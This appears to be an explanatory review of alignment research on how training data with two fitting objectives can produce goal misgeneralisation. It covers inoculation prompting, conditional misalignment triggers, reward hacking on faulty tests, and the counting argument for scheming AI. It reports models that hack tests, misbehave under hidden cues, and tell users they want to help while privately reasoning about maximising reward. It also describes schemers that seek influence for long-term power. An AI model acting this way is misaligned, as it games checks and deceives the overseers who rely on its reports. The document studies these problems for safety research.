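Inoculation also does not erase the behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that the behaviour can return under prompts that resemble the training prompt. In reinforcement learning, inoculation protects only partly against reward hacking, according to work cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*. Anthropic nevertheless describes using inoculation to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

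### Honest answers that taught reward hacking

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) found in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* that removing a request can lead a model to learn a behaviour, just as adding one can prevent it. They gave GPT-4o mini coding problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating that input as a special case. When the system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, it special-cased 28% of the time.

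The researchers then used the same prompt to collect honest answers. They sampled ten answers to each problem to find one without a hack, filtered out remaining hacks with a language model, and removed two or three more by hand. This left 146 examples. They trained one copy of GPT-4o mini on these answers with the original prompt, and another on the same answers with the request for hacks removed from the prompt.

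Both copies then attempted new problems of the same kind. The copy trained with the original prompt hacked less than before. The copy trained without the request hacked significantly more, even though every program it had learned from was honest. Both had trained on the same answers, so the difference in prompts changed what they learned from them.

One test in each problem was wrong, so no program could both solve the problem and pass all the tests. The final program in every training example solved the problem, so these programs fit only that objective. Azarbal and colleagues therefore distinguish their result from goal misgeneralisation.

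The likely cause is the reasoning that came before each program. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of them was wrong. In one example, the task was to return the largest of three numbers, but one test required the first. The reasoning included a plan to return the first number in certain cases to satisfy the tests, but the program that followed simply returned the largest.

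The supervised loss covers the reasoning as well as the program. When the prompt doesn't request hacks, the model is unlikely to plan to satisfy a wrong test, so training raises the probability of such a plan considerably. The honest program was already fairly likely, so training on it changes the model less. One commenter on the post suggested that the model learns to reason more about hacking, then hacks more because it tends to make its answers match its reasoning.

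Another possibility is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output that has no visible connection with it. This usually happens only when the two models are closely related, so Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, which had hacked often to begin with, hacked less. But in every model, training without the request led to more hacking than training with it. The researchers conclude that subliminal learning cannot be the whole cause.

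The post's experiments did not include a model trained on the programs alone, without the reasoning, which would show more directly whether the reasoning was responsible. The effect was also shown only on a single coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. In the post's most striking comparison, training on honest answers without the request for hacks produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks alone. But the ordinary training kept that request in its prompts, which probably acted as an inoculation and reduced the hacking it produced.

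### Removing a concept from the model's activity

Concept ablation fine-tuning, developed by Casademunt and colleagues (2025), removes a chosen concept from the model's internal activity during training, so the model has to find a solution that does not use that concept. The prompts and answers stay the same. Tan and colleagues mention the method as an existing way to learn one trait without another.

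At each layer, a model represents the text as a long list of numbers, or vector. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these vectors. If h is the model's current vector and v is a vector of length 1 that points in the concept's direction, one can remove the concept by computing

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

If the vectors have only two numbers each, with h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 1), then h′ = (3, 0). The second number no longer carries any information, so training cannot reward the model for using it.

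Developers can use the method without an instruction that the model will obey or examples in which the objectives differ, but they must know which concept belongs to the wrong objective and where the model represents it. If the model also represents the concept in other directions, training may use those instead. Removing the concept will also make the intended objective harder to learn if that objective depends on it. Removing a direction can backfire, as when Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from a model fine-tuned on medical advice.

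### How many separating examples are enough?

The most direct way to favour an objective is to add examples on which only that objective gives the right action. In the maze games of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, ordinary training taught the intended goal only when such examples made up at least about 1% or 10% of the levels, depending on the game. Agents trained with smaller shares, which went as low as 0.001%, did well on ordinary levels but pursued the rival goal on levels where the two goals conflicted.

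Language models have sometimes needed much less. Ten separating examples in 10,000 were enough to overcome RoBERTa's preference for one surface cue, and 2% of examples was enough to switch most of GLM's crew assignments from Charter to Coin. CoinRun agents improved greatly when 2% of levels were randomised.

The form of the training signal may explain part of the difference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem scales returns to lie between 0 and 1, so when 1% of levels are separating, pursuing the wrong goal lowers the average return by at most 0.01. A supervised loss has no such limit. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9 on that example, and if 1% of all examples are like this, they add about 0.07 to the average loss. The two scales are not directly comparable, but a supervised model that is confidently wrong receives a strong correction even from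 rare examples.

No single share works in every case, because the models also began with different preferences. A share that works for one pair of objectives is therefore a poor guide to another pair, and a developer who does not know the rival objective cannot tell in advance whether the data contain enough.

### Giving rare levels more weight

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried to get more out of rare separating levels by selecting levels according to regret. An agent's regret on a level is the difference between the best possible return and the return it can expect with its current policy:

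G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where π is the agent's policy, θ the level, V the expected return, and the maximum covers all possible policies π′.

Suppose a mouse always goes to the corner, and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of levels. The mouse's regret is zero when the cheese is in the corner and up to 1 when it isn't, so its average regret under ordinary training is at most 0.01, which is easy to overlook. An adversary that selects the levels with the most regret will choose those where the cheese is elsewhere, raising the average to as much as 1. Training on those levels rewards the mouse for going to the cheese.

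This leads to a guarantee that ordinary training doesn't offer. If the agent can observe the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training then finds a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum, its expected regret is at most ε on any mixture of the available levels, however rare those levels were in the original training distribution.

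Real methods only approximate this adversary, and the researchers tried two. The simpler one stores levels on which the agent has high regret and trains on them repeatedly while still sampling new levels. The other also makes small random changes to stored levels, which can fill the store with variations of a rare level. In the game with cheese in the corner, every version learned the intended goal when 1% of levels were separating, a tenth of the share that ordinary training needed. The best version, which edited levels and calculated regret exactly, was robust in all three games at every nonzero share they tested.

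To calculate regret exactly, one has to know the best possible return on each level. The researchers could compute that return for their small mazes, but in most environments one has to estimate it. Their estimate was the highest return the agent had ever achieved on the level. This worked badly in the game with keys and chests, because separating levels had many keys but few chests, and the agent seldom did well on them by chance. The estimate was therefore too low, and levels on which the agent had much to learn appeared to have little regret. With this estimate, the version that edited levels did worse than ordinary training.

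The method also cannot select separating levels that never appear, so when the original distribution contained none, it succeeded only if random edits could create them. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out that once an agent has reached the lowest worst-case regret it can guarantee, the adversary may keep choosing levels where the agent cannot improve further. The agent then stops learning, even if it could still improve on other levels. They propose a refinement that lets learning continue.

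### What each method requires

The methods need different kinds of knowledge:

| Method | What developers need |
|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the wrong objective that the model responds to |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | The wrong objective's location in the model's activity |
| Separating examples | Situations in which the objectives differ, and the right action in each |
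| Selecting levels by regret | A reward that is correct on every level, a way to estimate regret, and a source of separating levels |

Training on documents beforehand, as in *Model Spec Midtraining*, instead requires a description of the right objective.

Inoculation sometimes works with only a rough description of the wrong objective. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, on reward hacking and on odd tastes in art and music, and each caused some emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the broad misalignment in all three cases, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour. In another test, a model learned to misbehave whenever a particular string of characters appeared in the prompt. An inoculation that mentioned "an unusual token", but didn't name the string or identify the bad examples, largely prevented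 this.

But describing the wrong feature helps little. Wichers and colleagues trained a Llama model to rate restaurant reviews, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambience always had high ratings and the others had low ones. The model lost accuracy when they tested it with this pattern reversed, but telling it during training to rate reviews higher if they mentioned ambience prevented most of that loss. Instructions that named food or shoe size instead were much less effective.

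Developers can also combine inoculation with separating examples. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds clean examples, which lack the unwanted trait, to the inoculated ones. Some have neutral or unrelated prompts, and others have prompts that negate the inoculation instruction. These examples are evidence that the trait belongs only with the instruction, so the method no longer depends entirely on how the model generalizes from ambiguous data.

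Selecting levels by regret is the only method in the table that doesn't require knowing the wrong objective or the situations where the two objectives differ, because the search finds those situations itself. But it relies heavily on the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward remains correct on rare levels, and they acknowledge that in practice it may be wrong on exactly those levels. If it is, an agent that does the right thing on such a level will appear to have high regret, and the method will repeatedly train it to do the wrong thing.

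## Has the model learnt a goal or a shortcut?

In the experiments described so far, researchers infer a model's objective from what it chooses when two objectives conflict. But several rules may lead to the same choice on a single input. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, for example, might have been heading for the end wall or just moving right. To tell an objective from a shortcut, researchers have to vary the tests, and each kind of variation rules out different shortcuts.

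### Stars, moons and the smell of paint

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many earlier failures under the name "shortcuts", which it defines as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In its simplest example, a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when position no longer predicted the shape, it did no better than guessing.

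At least three rules fitted the training pictures: sort by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Moving the shapes around separates the position rule from the other two. A network that passed this test might still be counting pixels, and ruling that out would take another test with shapes of varying size.

Animal researchers have the same problem. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, despite having poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and the apparent ability disappeared once the researchers controlled for smell. Geirhos and colleagues adapt a rule from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan and recommend never crediting a network with a high-level ability if shortcut learning adequately explains its results. This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the ability,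 but it does not show that the shortcut is the more likely explanation in any particular case.

A practical way to apply the rule is to run a baseline that cannot use the intended feature. If a model can answer questions about a film without seeing it, a good score on those questions is poor evidence that a model understands films. The blind policy in CoinRun served the same purpose.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong thing

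Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization*, attribute an unintended goal to a model only if it keeps its abilities in the new situation and behaves nearly optimally there for some non-trivial task. They count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a change of prompt or a short fine-tuning run, can make it perform the task well. They call this definition of capability provisional.

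One of their examples is an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles, in an order that changed from episode to episode. The agent received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, it often had a partner that visited the spheres in the correct order, so it could earn rewards by following. Sometimes the partner disappeared partway through, and the agent continued in the order it had seen.

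The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it, incurring repeated penalties, and scored far worse than a random agent. The agent could observe its past rewards, so it had the information to notice the mistake. It still moved skilfully around obstacles, unlike the same agent with its view turned upside down.

Following the partner is a shortcut to the intended objective, because it leads to the right spheres only when the partner happens to know the order. But the following itself is flexible, since the agent has to find its way past obstacles to keep up. The agent got no reward for staying close to the partner, but an additional loss trained it to predict where the partner was, which may have encouraged it to follow.

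The competence requirement separates a model that pursues the wrong objective from one that has broken down. It doesn't separate goals from shortcuts, and Shah and colleagues apply it to both. They discuss an image classifier that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. On their reading, this classifier can count as having the misgeneralised goal of detecting rulers.

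### Does the word "goal" add anything?

The ruler example suggests the deflationary view that a network turns inputs into outputs, and a full description of how it generalises leaves nothing out. On this view, calling a pattern of generalisation a goal adds only misleading associations with human wanting and planning. For example, saying that the classifier aims to detect rulers would add no information beyond saying that it responds to them.

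The usual reply is that the word "goal" is justified when it helps predict behaviour in new situations. Shah and colleagues base their definition on the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. A list of observed patterns doesn't cover untried cases, but the goal "follow the partner" gives a testable prediction that the agent will take whatever route a new partner takes, even a pointless one, and will get around the obstacles on the way.

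The test is whether a short description of an aim predicts new cases better than an equally short description of a cue. By this test, the deflationary view is right about the ruler detector, because "aims to detect rulers" and "responds to rulers" predict the same things. It is less convincing for the partner-following agent, whose movements would take a long list of separate patterns to describe.

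Some cases lie between a goal and a shortcut. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples in which it asked for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. It usually asked the right number of questions when a new expression had one or three unknowns, which rules out the habit of always asking two. But it still asked "What's 6?" when given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2. The researchers describe the goal as asking at least one question before answering, but "always start with a question" fits equally well and sounds much more like a habit.

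### Different routes and unfamiliar subjects

One way to test whether a model has learnt a goal is to change the actions needed to reach the same outcome, because a memorised sequence of actions should then fail. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on successful games of Make Me Say, in which one player tries to get the other to say a secret word without using it or revealing the aim. The other player starts the conversation, so a fixed script would not work for long. The trained models won more often than the original GPT-4o did when it was given instructions and space to reason in writing.

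This rules out a fixed script, but not a set of conversational lures that happens to work on GPT-4o mini, which was the opponent in both training and testing. Varying the route also doesn't show whether an agent relies on a cue that is present on every route. The partner-following agent reached the right spheres by many different paths, but the partner was present on all of them.

Another test is to try the model on a subject that the ambiguous training did not cover, as when the cheese models had to choose between works of art or between means of transport. Success shows that the model learned more than a set of answers about cheese, but not that it learned the proposed objective, because a broad change in tone or a general loss of safety training can also affect many subjects. Failure is hard to interpret too, since the model may follow the objective only when some cue from training is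 present.

### Consistent choices and reworded questions

If a model's choices between new pairs of options fit a single ranking, as the maze agents' choices largely did, the model is probably not choosing at random or treating each pair as a separate problem. But a shortcut, such as always picking the option with the shorter name, can also produce a perfectly consistent ranking. A test for a preference for cheap goods therefore needs cheap goods with long names, expensive ones with short names, and similar controls for any other cue that tends to vary with price.

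Paraphrasing the test prompts shows whether a result depends on their exact wording. For one of their questions, Betley and colleagues averaged the answers over 20 paraphrases and both orders of the answer options, which also cancels out any preference for the first option. However, paraphrases usually keep the same language, subject and required answer format, so if the model is responding to one of these, the result will stay the same however many paraphrases are used.

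### Asking the model

Researchers can also ask a model what it has learned. Betley and colleagues wrote 500 questions offering a choice between a safer and a riskier option, such as $50 for certain or a 50% chance of $100. They fine-tuned some models to take the riskier option every time and others to take the safer one. The training data contained no words such as "risk" and no description of the pattern. When asked to describe its attitude to risk in one word, a GPT-4o model trained on safe choices always answered "cautious". One trained on risky choices answered "bold", "aggressive" or "reckless" 97% of the time.

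The models were not trained to describe themselves this way, so the answers show that the training affected more than their choices between lotteries. But the answers might still reflect a loose association with risk. When the researchers asked how risk-seeking "my friend Lucy" was, the answers also shifted in the trained direction, though by less. The researchers then added training questions about six other people, answered as the original GPT-4o would have answered. This almost eliminated the shift in answers about other people, including those who were not in the new data, and hardly weakened the models' descriptions of themselves.

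The Make Me Say models could also report what they had learned. They scored above 0.9 out of 1 on questions that asked them to identify or describe the secret word. They scored lower on questions about the purpose of the game, but still clearly above the baselines.

Self-description worked less well when the behaviour depended on a trigger. In one version of the game, the secret word depended on the first three digits of a code in the user's message. The researchers asked the models whether their behaviour depended in an unusual way on some feature of the message. The models gave "yes" an average probability of 0.95, compared with 0.75 for models trained on the same material but with no connection between the codes and the secret words.

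Suppose a model is equally likely to come from either group, and that models answer "yes" at these rates. A "yes" raises the probability that the model has a trigger from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.75), or about 56%. A "no" lowers it to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.25), or about 17%. A "yes" is therefore less informative than a "no", though it is more likely to worry a developer. The models also showed no real ability to name the code that went with a given word.

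A model may also give a false answer. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, who worked on *Tell Me About Yourself*, describes an Anthropic study in which models had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When a user asked one of these models about its goals, it wrote in its reasoning that it really wanted as much reward as possible, then told the user that it wanted to be helpful. The two GLM models that knew the Charter equally well showed that even an accurate description of a rule is weak evidence that a model follows it.

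### Measuring the model's internal activity

Internal measurements can help to show whether behaviour in different tests has a common cause. One method compares a model's activity on examples with and without some trait. If h is the vector of activity at one layer, the simplest version takes the difference between the two averages,

v = average of h with the trait − average of h without it,

and adds a multiple of v to the model's activity, or subtracts it, while the model answers. If this changes the model's choices in many unrelated tests, those choices probably share a cause. But v captures everything that differed between the two sets of examples. If the examples of one objective were also more formal, v will partly represent formality. Evans says that such directions give researchers leverage over a behaviour without explaining the model's whole conception of something like evil.

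Activation oracles, a more ambitious method, are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity in ordinary words. According to Evans, they can recover information that a model is hiding, but they also invent explanations. He thinks they may be able to detect that a malicious trigger is active, but is less hopeful that they can find an inactive one or work out what would set it off. An internal measurement on ordinary prompts may therefore miss a conditional objective, as a behavioural test does, because those prompts don't activate it.

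### Traits tied to the training prompt

Conditional behaviour has already made results from inoculation prompting harder to interpret. If the unwanted trait is missing once the training instruction is removed, the instruction may have accounted for the trait during training, as the method intends. But a model may also tie what it learns to any fixed feature of the training prompts and show less of it when that feature is absent, which researchers call conditionalization. Removing the instruction makes the test prompts less like the training prompts, so a trait can seem to vanish for a reason unrelated to the instruction's meaning.

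Researchers repeated seven inoculation set-ups with extra comparisons to separate the two explanations. They trained some models with an irrelevant sentence, such as a statement about Venus, in place of the instruction. They trained others with many rewordings of the instruction, often thousands, so that no single phrase marked the training data.

In one set-up, a Qwen model learned to answer in French and in a playful tone under an instruction that asked for playfulness. When the instruction always had the same wording, the model later showed less of both traits, although only playfulness was unwanted. Irrelevant sentences also suppressed some traits, partly or completely. When the instruction was reworded in thousands of ways, most of the French returned and playfulness increased only slightly.

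In other set-ups, rewording usually brought back the unwanted trait as well. It removed most of the instruction's reduction in emergent misalignment when the training data showed reward hacking, and all of it when the data was insecure code. In both cases, training with Qwen's default system prompt and testing with "You are a helpful assistant" gave less misalignment than using the second prompt for both. Neither prompt mentions misbehaviour, so the mismatch alone appears to have made the models look safer.

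Some instructions were flawed in a different way, because they asked for exactly what the training data showed, such as insecure code. The model already produced the right kind of answer when given them, so it had little left to learn. If it lacks a trait after training, the reason may be only that training had little effect of any kind.

Conditionalization doesn't explain all the results. In the test with Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant sentences made both traits generalise more strongly. The experiments also used small models, with one random seed per condition. Rewording an instruction may weaken genuine inoculation too. The researchers could not say how much of the published effect comes from conditionalization, but they still think inoculation mainly does what its inventors claim when it works well.

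The same confound can affect experiments on ambiguous data. If one group's training prompts resemble the test prompts more closely than another's, the groups may behave differently on the test even though they learned the same objective equally well.

### Misalignment that returns in familiar contexts

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that a trait that seems to be gone can return when a prompt resembles the training data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient. The models gave no misaligned answers to standard questions on other subjects, whether fish dishes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data.

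The researchers then rewrote the questions to mention fish or the sea. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 4.3% of requests for a quick way to make money in the maritime industry and to 8.7% of messages from someone bored on a fishing trip, compared with 0% of the matching questions that didn't mention fish or the sea. The model was as accurate as the original on a standard test of truthfulness.

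The recipes fit both "poison fish dishes" and "behave badly when the sea comes up", while the normal recipes are evidence against "behave badly everywhere". The model followed the broader of the first two objectives at least some of the time. Testing it only on money-making would not have revealed this, even though money-making was a new subject.

Other experiments trained models on insecure code, which normally causes emergent misalignment. The researchers tried to prevent it by mixing in good chat answers, by training on good answers afterwards, or by having the user ask for insecure code for teaching purposes. They then asked the models the standard questions with and without a cue from training. The cue was a mention of preparing class materials for the models trained on teaching requests, and a request to format the answer as a Python string for the others.

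| Model and training | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good answers | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good answers | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |

The effect is large for the mixtures and very small after 10,000 good answers. It also depends on the model, since GPT-4o's rate was only 0.3% in the teaching experiment. The rate for GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code stayed near zero even with the class-materials prompt, so the cue alone did not cause the bad answers.

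Inoculation left similar triggers in models trained on a dataset that combined 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 harmless personal facts matching Hitler's biography. Only the answers containing those facts used an unusual format. After training on this dataset, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt asked for that format. To inoculate against this, the researchers trained ten more models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them almost never called themselves Hitler without the instruction, but did so almost every time with it. The researchers left the tenth out of the later analysis.

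An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. The effect of some triggers depended heavily on chance. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the persona appeared in 0% of answers in some training runs and 90% in others. A different inoculation instruction worked much better, and only prompts very close to it restored the persona.

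Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lowers the loss both by changing the model's general tendencies and by teaching it tendencies tied to particular contexts. Good examples counteract the general change but do less against the contextual tendencies, presumably because few of those examples contain the relevant cues.

Training a model on its own answers reduced the problem. In an experiment with deliberately false trivia answers, when the inoculation instruction was present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Including written reasoning also seemed to help DeepSeek-V3.1, whose rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1%. But the rate was already down to 6.3% when the answers came from the same reasoning process with the reasoning deleted, so the reasoning text accounts for only the drop from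 6.3% to 3.1%.

These were small supervised experiments and did not test full reinforcement learning. The researchers also knew what the training data contained, so they could choose cues to match it. A developer who does not know which examples were bad has no obvious reason to ask the model about a specific topic such as fishing trips.

### A worked example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, researchers expose one group of models to objective A and another to objective B, then train both groups on the same data, which fits both objectives. In tests where the two objectives lead to different choices, the first group chooses A 80% of the time and the second 25%. With exposure alone, the first group chooses A 55% of the time and the second 45%.

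After exposure alone, the two groups' choices of A differed by 10 points (55 versus 45). Training on the same ambiguous data then raised the first group's choices of A from 55 to 80 and lowered the second group's from 45 to 25, which widened the gap by 45 points, to 55. This looks like strong evidence that exposure determined how the models interpreted the data.

Now the researchers paraphrase the tests, and the groups choose A 52% and 47% of the time. The total gap has shrunk from 55 points to 5, so most of what the models had learned was tied to the original wording. To find out how much of the remaining gap comes from the ambiguous training, the researchers must also give the paraphrased tests to the models that had exposure alone. If those models choose A 51% and 48% of the time, exposure accounts for 3 of the 5 points and ambiguous training for 2.

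Chance could easily explain such a small difference. If each percentage comes from 200 independent choices, the standard error of the 5-point gap is about 5 points. For the original 45-point gap, it is about 6.5 points. The true uncertainty is larger if all the choices come from one training run per group.

The paraphrased tests don't show whether the models learned answers to particular phrases or follow a broader objective only when those phrases appear, just as the recipe models misbehaved only when the sea came up. The researchers could find out by keeping the original wording and changing the subject of the choices. If the gap returns on subjects that neither the exposure nor the ambiguous data covered, the wording triggers a broader objective.

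## What does this imply for goal misgeneralisation in more capable systems?

The CoinRun agent could learn to pursue the coin or the end of the level, but a network that small has no knowledge of how training works, so it could not aim at reward itself. A more capable system may have that knowledge, in which case objectives such as "get a high reward" also fit its training data. The behavioural selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed in December 2025, describes which objectives training would favour in such a system. Under this model, training would favour several very different objectives equally, and researchers disagree about how to estimate which of them the system would learn.

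### The behavioural selection model

The model treats training as selection among cognitive patterns, which are parts of a network's computation that can influence its actions. Training strengthens a pattern if the pattern's actions earn reward. The patterns with the most influence on the finished system should therefore be those whose actions did most to strengthen them. Mallen and Shlegeris call these the fittest patterns.

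Consider an agent that writes programs and earns a reward when a program passes a set of tests. The model represents the possible consequences of the agent's actions as a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects. A simplified version for this agent is a single chain:

program written → tests passed → high reward → influence on the deployed system → long-term power

Patterns differ in which part of the chain they aim at, and three kinds can be maximally fit:

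- A *fitness-seeker* aims at influence on the deployed system, or at something just before it, such as reward.
- A *schemer* aims at something that comes after. It has some long-term goal, which could be almost anything, and seeks influence as a means to it.
- A *patchwork* of narrower motives (a "kludge", in the original wording) aims at points before reward. The coding agent might have learnt to write tidy programs, to treat known test inputs as special cases and to tell users what they like to hear.

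All three produce the same programs in training. If a test is wrong and the agent can pass it only by special-casing the input, all three will do so. A model's exploiting faulty tests is therefore poor evidence about which motivation it has. Outside training, they could behave very differently. A reward-seeker may look for new ways to get a high score when they become available, while a patchwork tuned to the training tasks is unlikely to pursue an unfamiliar strategy competently. Of these two, only the reward-seeker would clearly be a case of goal misgeneralisation, as the patchwork looks more like a collection of shortcuts.

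Fitness-seekers can also differ among themselves. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes an agent that values the reward for a whole episode from one that values only the return on its current action,

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …,

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is a discount on later rewards. Developers usually give a language model one reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, the return on every action then equals that reward, so the two objectives are behaviourally equivalent. They can come apart if different steps earn different rewards.

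### Implicit priors and flawed rewards

Selection does not favour one motivation over another when both are equally fit. The authors attribute which one emerges to implicit priors, their term for the other properties that make a motivation more or less likely to emerge. These would include the simplicity preferences measured in small networks and the effects of earlier training on the weights.

Redwood Research discusses two possible priors. The first favours fitness-seekers and schemers over models with a patchwork of goals, because training can reinforce a single goal that applies in every context more often than any one part of a patchwork. The second favours fitness-seekers over schemers, because a schemer must also reason from its long-term goal to the need to be selected. This step always reaches the same conclusion in training and the network could do without it, so it may atrophy,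 leaving a pattern that seeks selection for its own sake.

The intended motivation, "write the program the user wants", may not be among the fittest at all. It is as fit as the others if the tests are always right, but it earns less wherever a wrong test rewards special-casing. A formula shows how much this can matter. As Belrose and Pope (2024) note in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model is a form of Bayesian inference, in which the reward serves as evidence. If we treat the choice between motivations A and B as the model's first action in each episode, the best policy under such a penalty satisfies

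odds after training = odds before training × exp((R_A − R_B) / β),

where the odds are those of A against B, R is the average reward each motivation earns and β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the odds start at 99 to 1 for the intended motivation, β is 0.01, and 5% of tasks have a test that only special-casing can pass. The intended motivation then earns 0.95 on average and its rival earns 1. Training multiplies the odds by e^(−5), or about 1/148, so the probability of the intended motivation falls from 99% to 40%. Halving β would lower it to below 0.5%. If every test were right, both motivations would earn 1 and the probability would stay at 99%. These numbers are invented, and real training only approximates the formula, but in the formula a flawed reward lowers the odds of the intended motivation, and harder training lowers them further. Two rivals that both earn 1, such as a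 reward-seeker and a schemer, keep the same odds relative to each other.

Correcting the tests is one way to help the intended motivation, and inoculation prompting may be another. If the training prompt asks the agent to pass the tests by any means, an agent that wants to do what the user asks will also special-case the incorrect tests and so earn the full reward.

According to a later clarification, the model leaves out reflection, which might be the dominant cause of an AI's motivations. A system that deliberates about its aims or keeps memories between tasks could change those aims after training. Similarly, natural selection explains only part of human motivation, and culture explains much of the rest. The model also leaves out how a motivation would arise, but training cannot reinforce a fit motivation that never appears.

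### The counting argument

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) tries to estimate the odds of different motivations by counting how many objectives there are of each kind. An aligned model and one that only acts aligned behave identically in training, so which one training produces depends on inductive bias. He borrows an analogy from Shlegeris, in which God looks for people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther follows it because he has studied it and cares about doing what it says. Blaise Pascal, who argued that belief in God is a good bet, follows it for the payoff.

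Mark Xu (2020), in *Does SGD produce deceptive alignment*, had already used the analogy to compare how many possible models there are of each kind. There are few possible Luthers, because it is hard to point reliably to the Bible, but anyone with Pascal's beliefs about God could become another Pascal. A random model that does well in training is therefore likely to be a Pascal, and anyone who expects otherwise has to show that training favours the other two kinds.

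*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the argument in more detail. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins within an episode. To do well, a non-schemer has to value coins, something closely correlated with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness over all future time and would still collect coins, as long as good performance in training is an effective way to gain power later. So more possible schemers than non-schemers would do well in training, and other things equal, one should expect a schemer.

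Carlsmith does not rely on this "strict" version, because it assumes that training is about equally likely to select any individual model. He compares this to guessing where Bob had dinner by counting restaurants. A town may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but that ratio is a poor guide to where Bob ate if he prefers Mexican food. Carlsmith is influenced by what he calls the hazy counting argument, which is that a model could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to expect something else. His gut estimate of the probability of scheming is about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans and understands its own situation, if developers train it with standard methods on long, varied real-world tasks.

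He also shows that it may matter little if one kind of goal far outnumbers the other. If there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, but each training step could halve the number of remaining goals, 100 steps would be enough to overcome the difference. Large training runs have far more steps. But the steps help only if they favour one kind of goal over the other. When both kinds earn the same reward and are equally easy for the network to implement, further training adds no evidence for either, just as more CoinRun levels with the coin at the end added none.

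### Counting functions or counting networks?

Belrose and Pope object that similar reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. In one of their examples, a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. It could fit those examples and give any answers to the rest, and almost all functions that fit them do badly on the other problems. Yet trained networks generalise, even though they can also learn the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on other data, and found many such networks close to the ones that ordinary training produces.

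Belrose and Pope argue that the mistake is relying on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. The resulting probabilities depend on how the possibilities are divided. Dividing them into "the model schemes" and "it does not" would give scheming a probability of 50%, however many goals there are. Without the principle, they see little reason to expect schemers and put the probability of scheming emerging by itself at 0.1% or less.

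In the discussion that followed, defenders of the argument answered that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Many different networks compute the same function, and simple functions tend to have more networks than complicated ones. Short computer programs show the difference. Let every program be 30 bits long, and let a general rule take 10 bits to write. The remaining 20 bits can have any values without affecting the output, so 2^20 programs, about a million, implement the rule. Memorising the examples takes 25 bits, and the last 5 determine what the program does with unseen inputs. That allows 32 memorising programs, each computing a different function. If one counts functions, memorisation wins by 32 to 1, but if one counts programs, the rule wins by 32,768 to 1. (The local learning coefficient applies a similar idea to real networks.)

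So a more careful count does not predict that networks fail to generalise, but it may still favour schemers. Suppose the intended goal takes g bits to specify, and a schemer needs s extra bits for the reasoning that leads it to perform well in training. If any goal would do for the schemer, its g goal bits can take any value, and the ratio of schemers to aligned programs is 2^(g − s) to 1. With g = 12 and s = 8, schemers outnumber aligned programs 16 to 1. If g is 5 and s is still 8, there are 8 aligned programs for every schemer. The result therefore depends on whether g is larger than s, and nobody has measured either.

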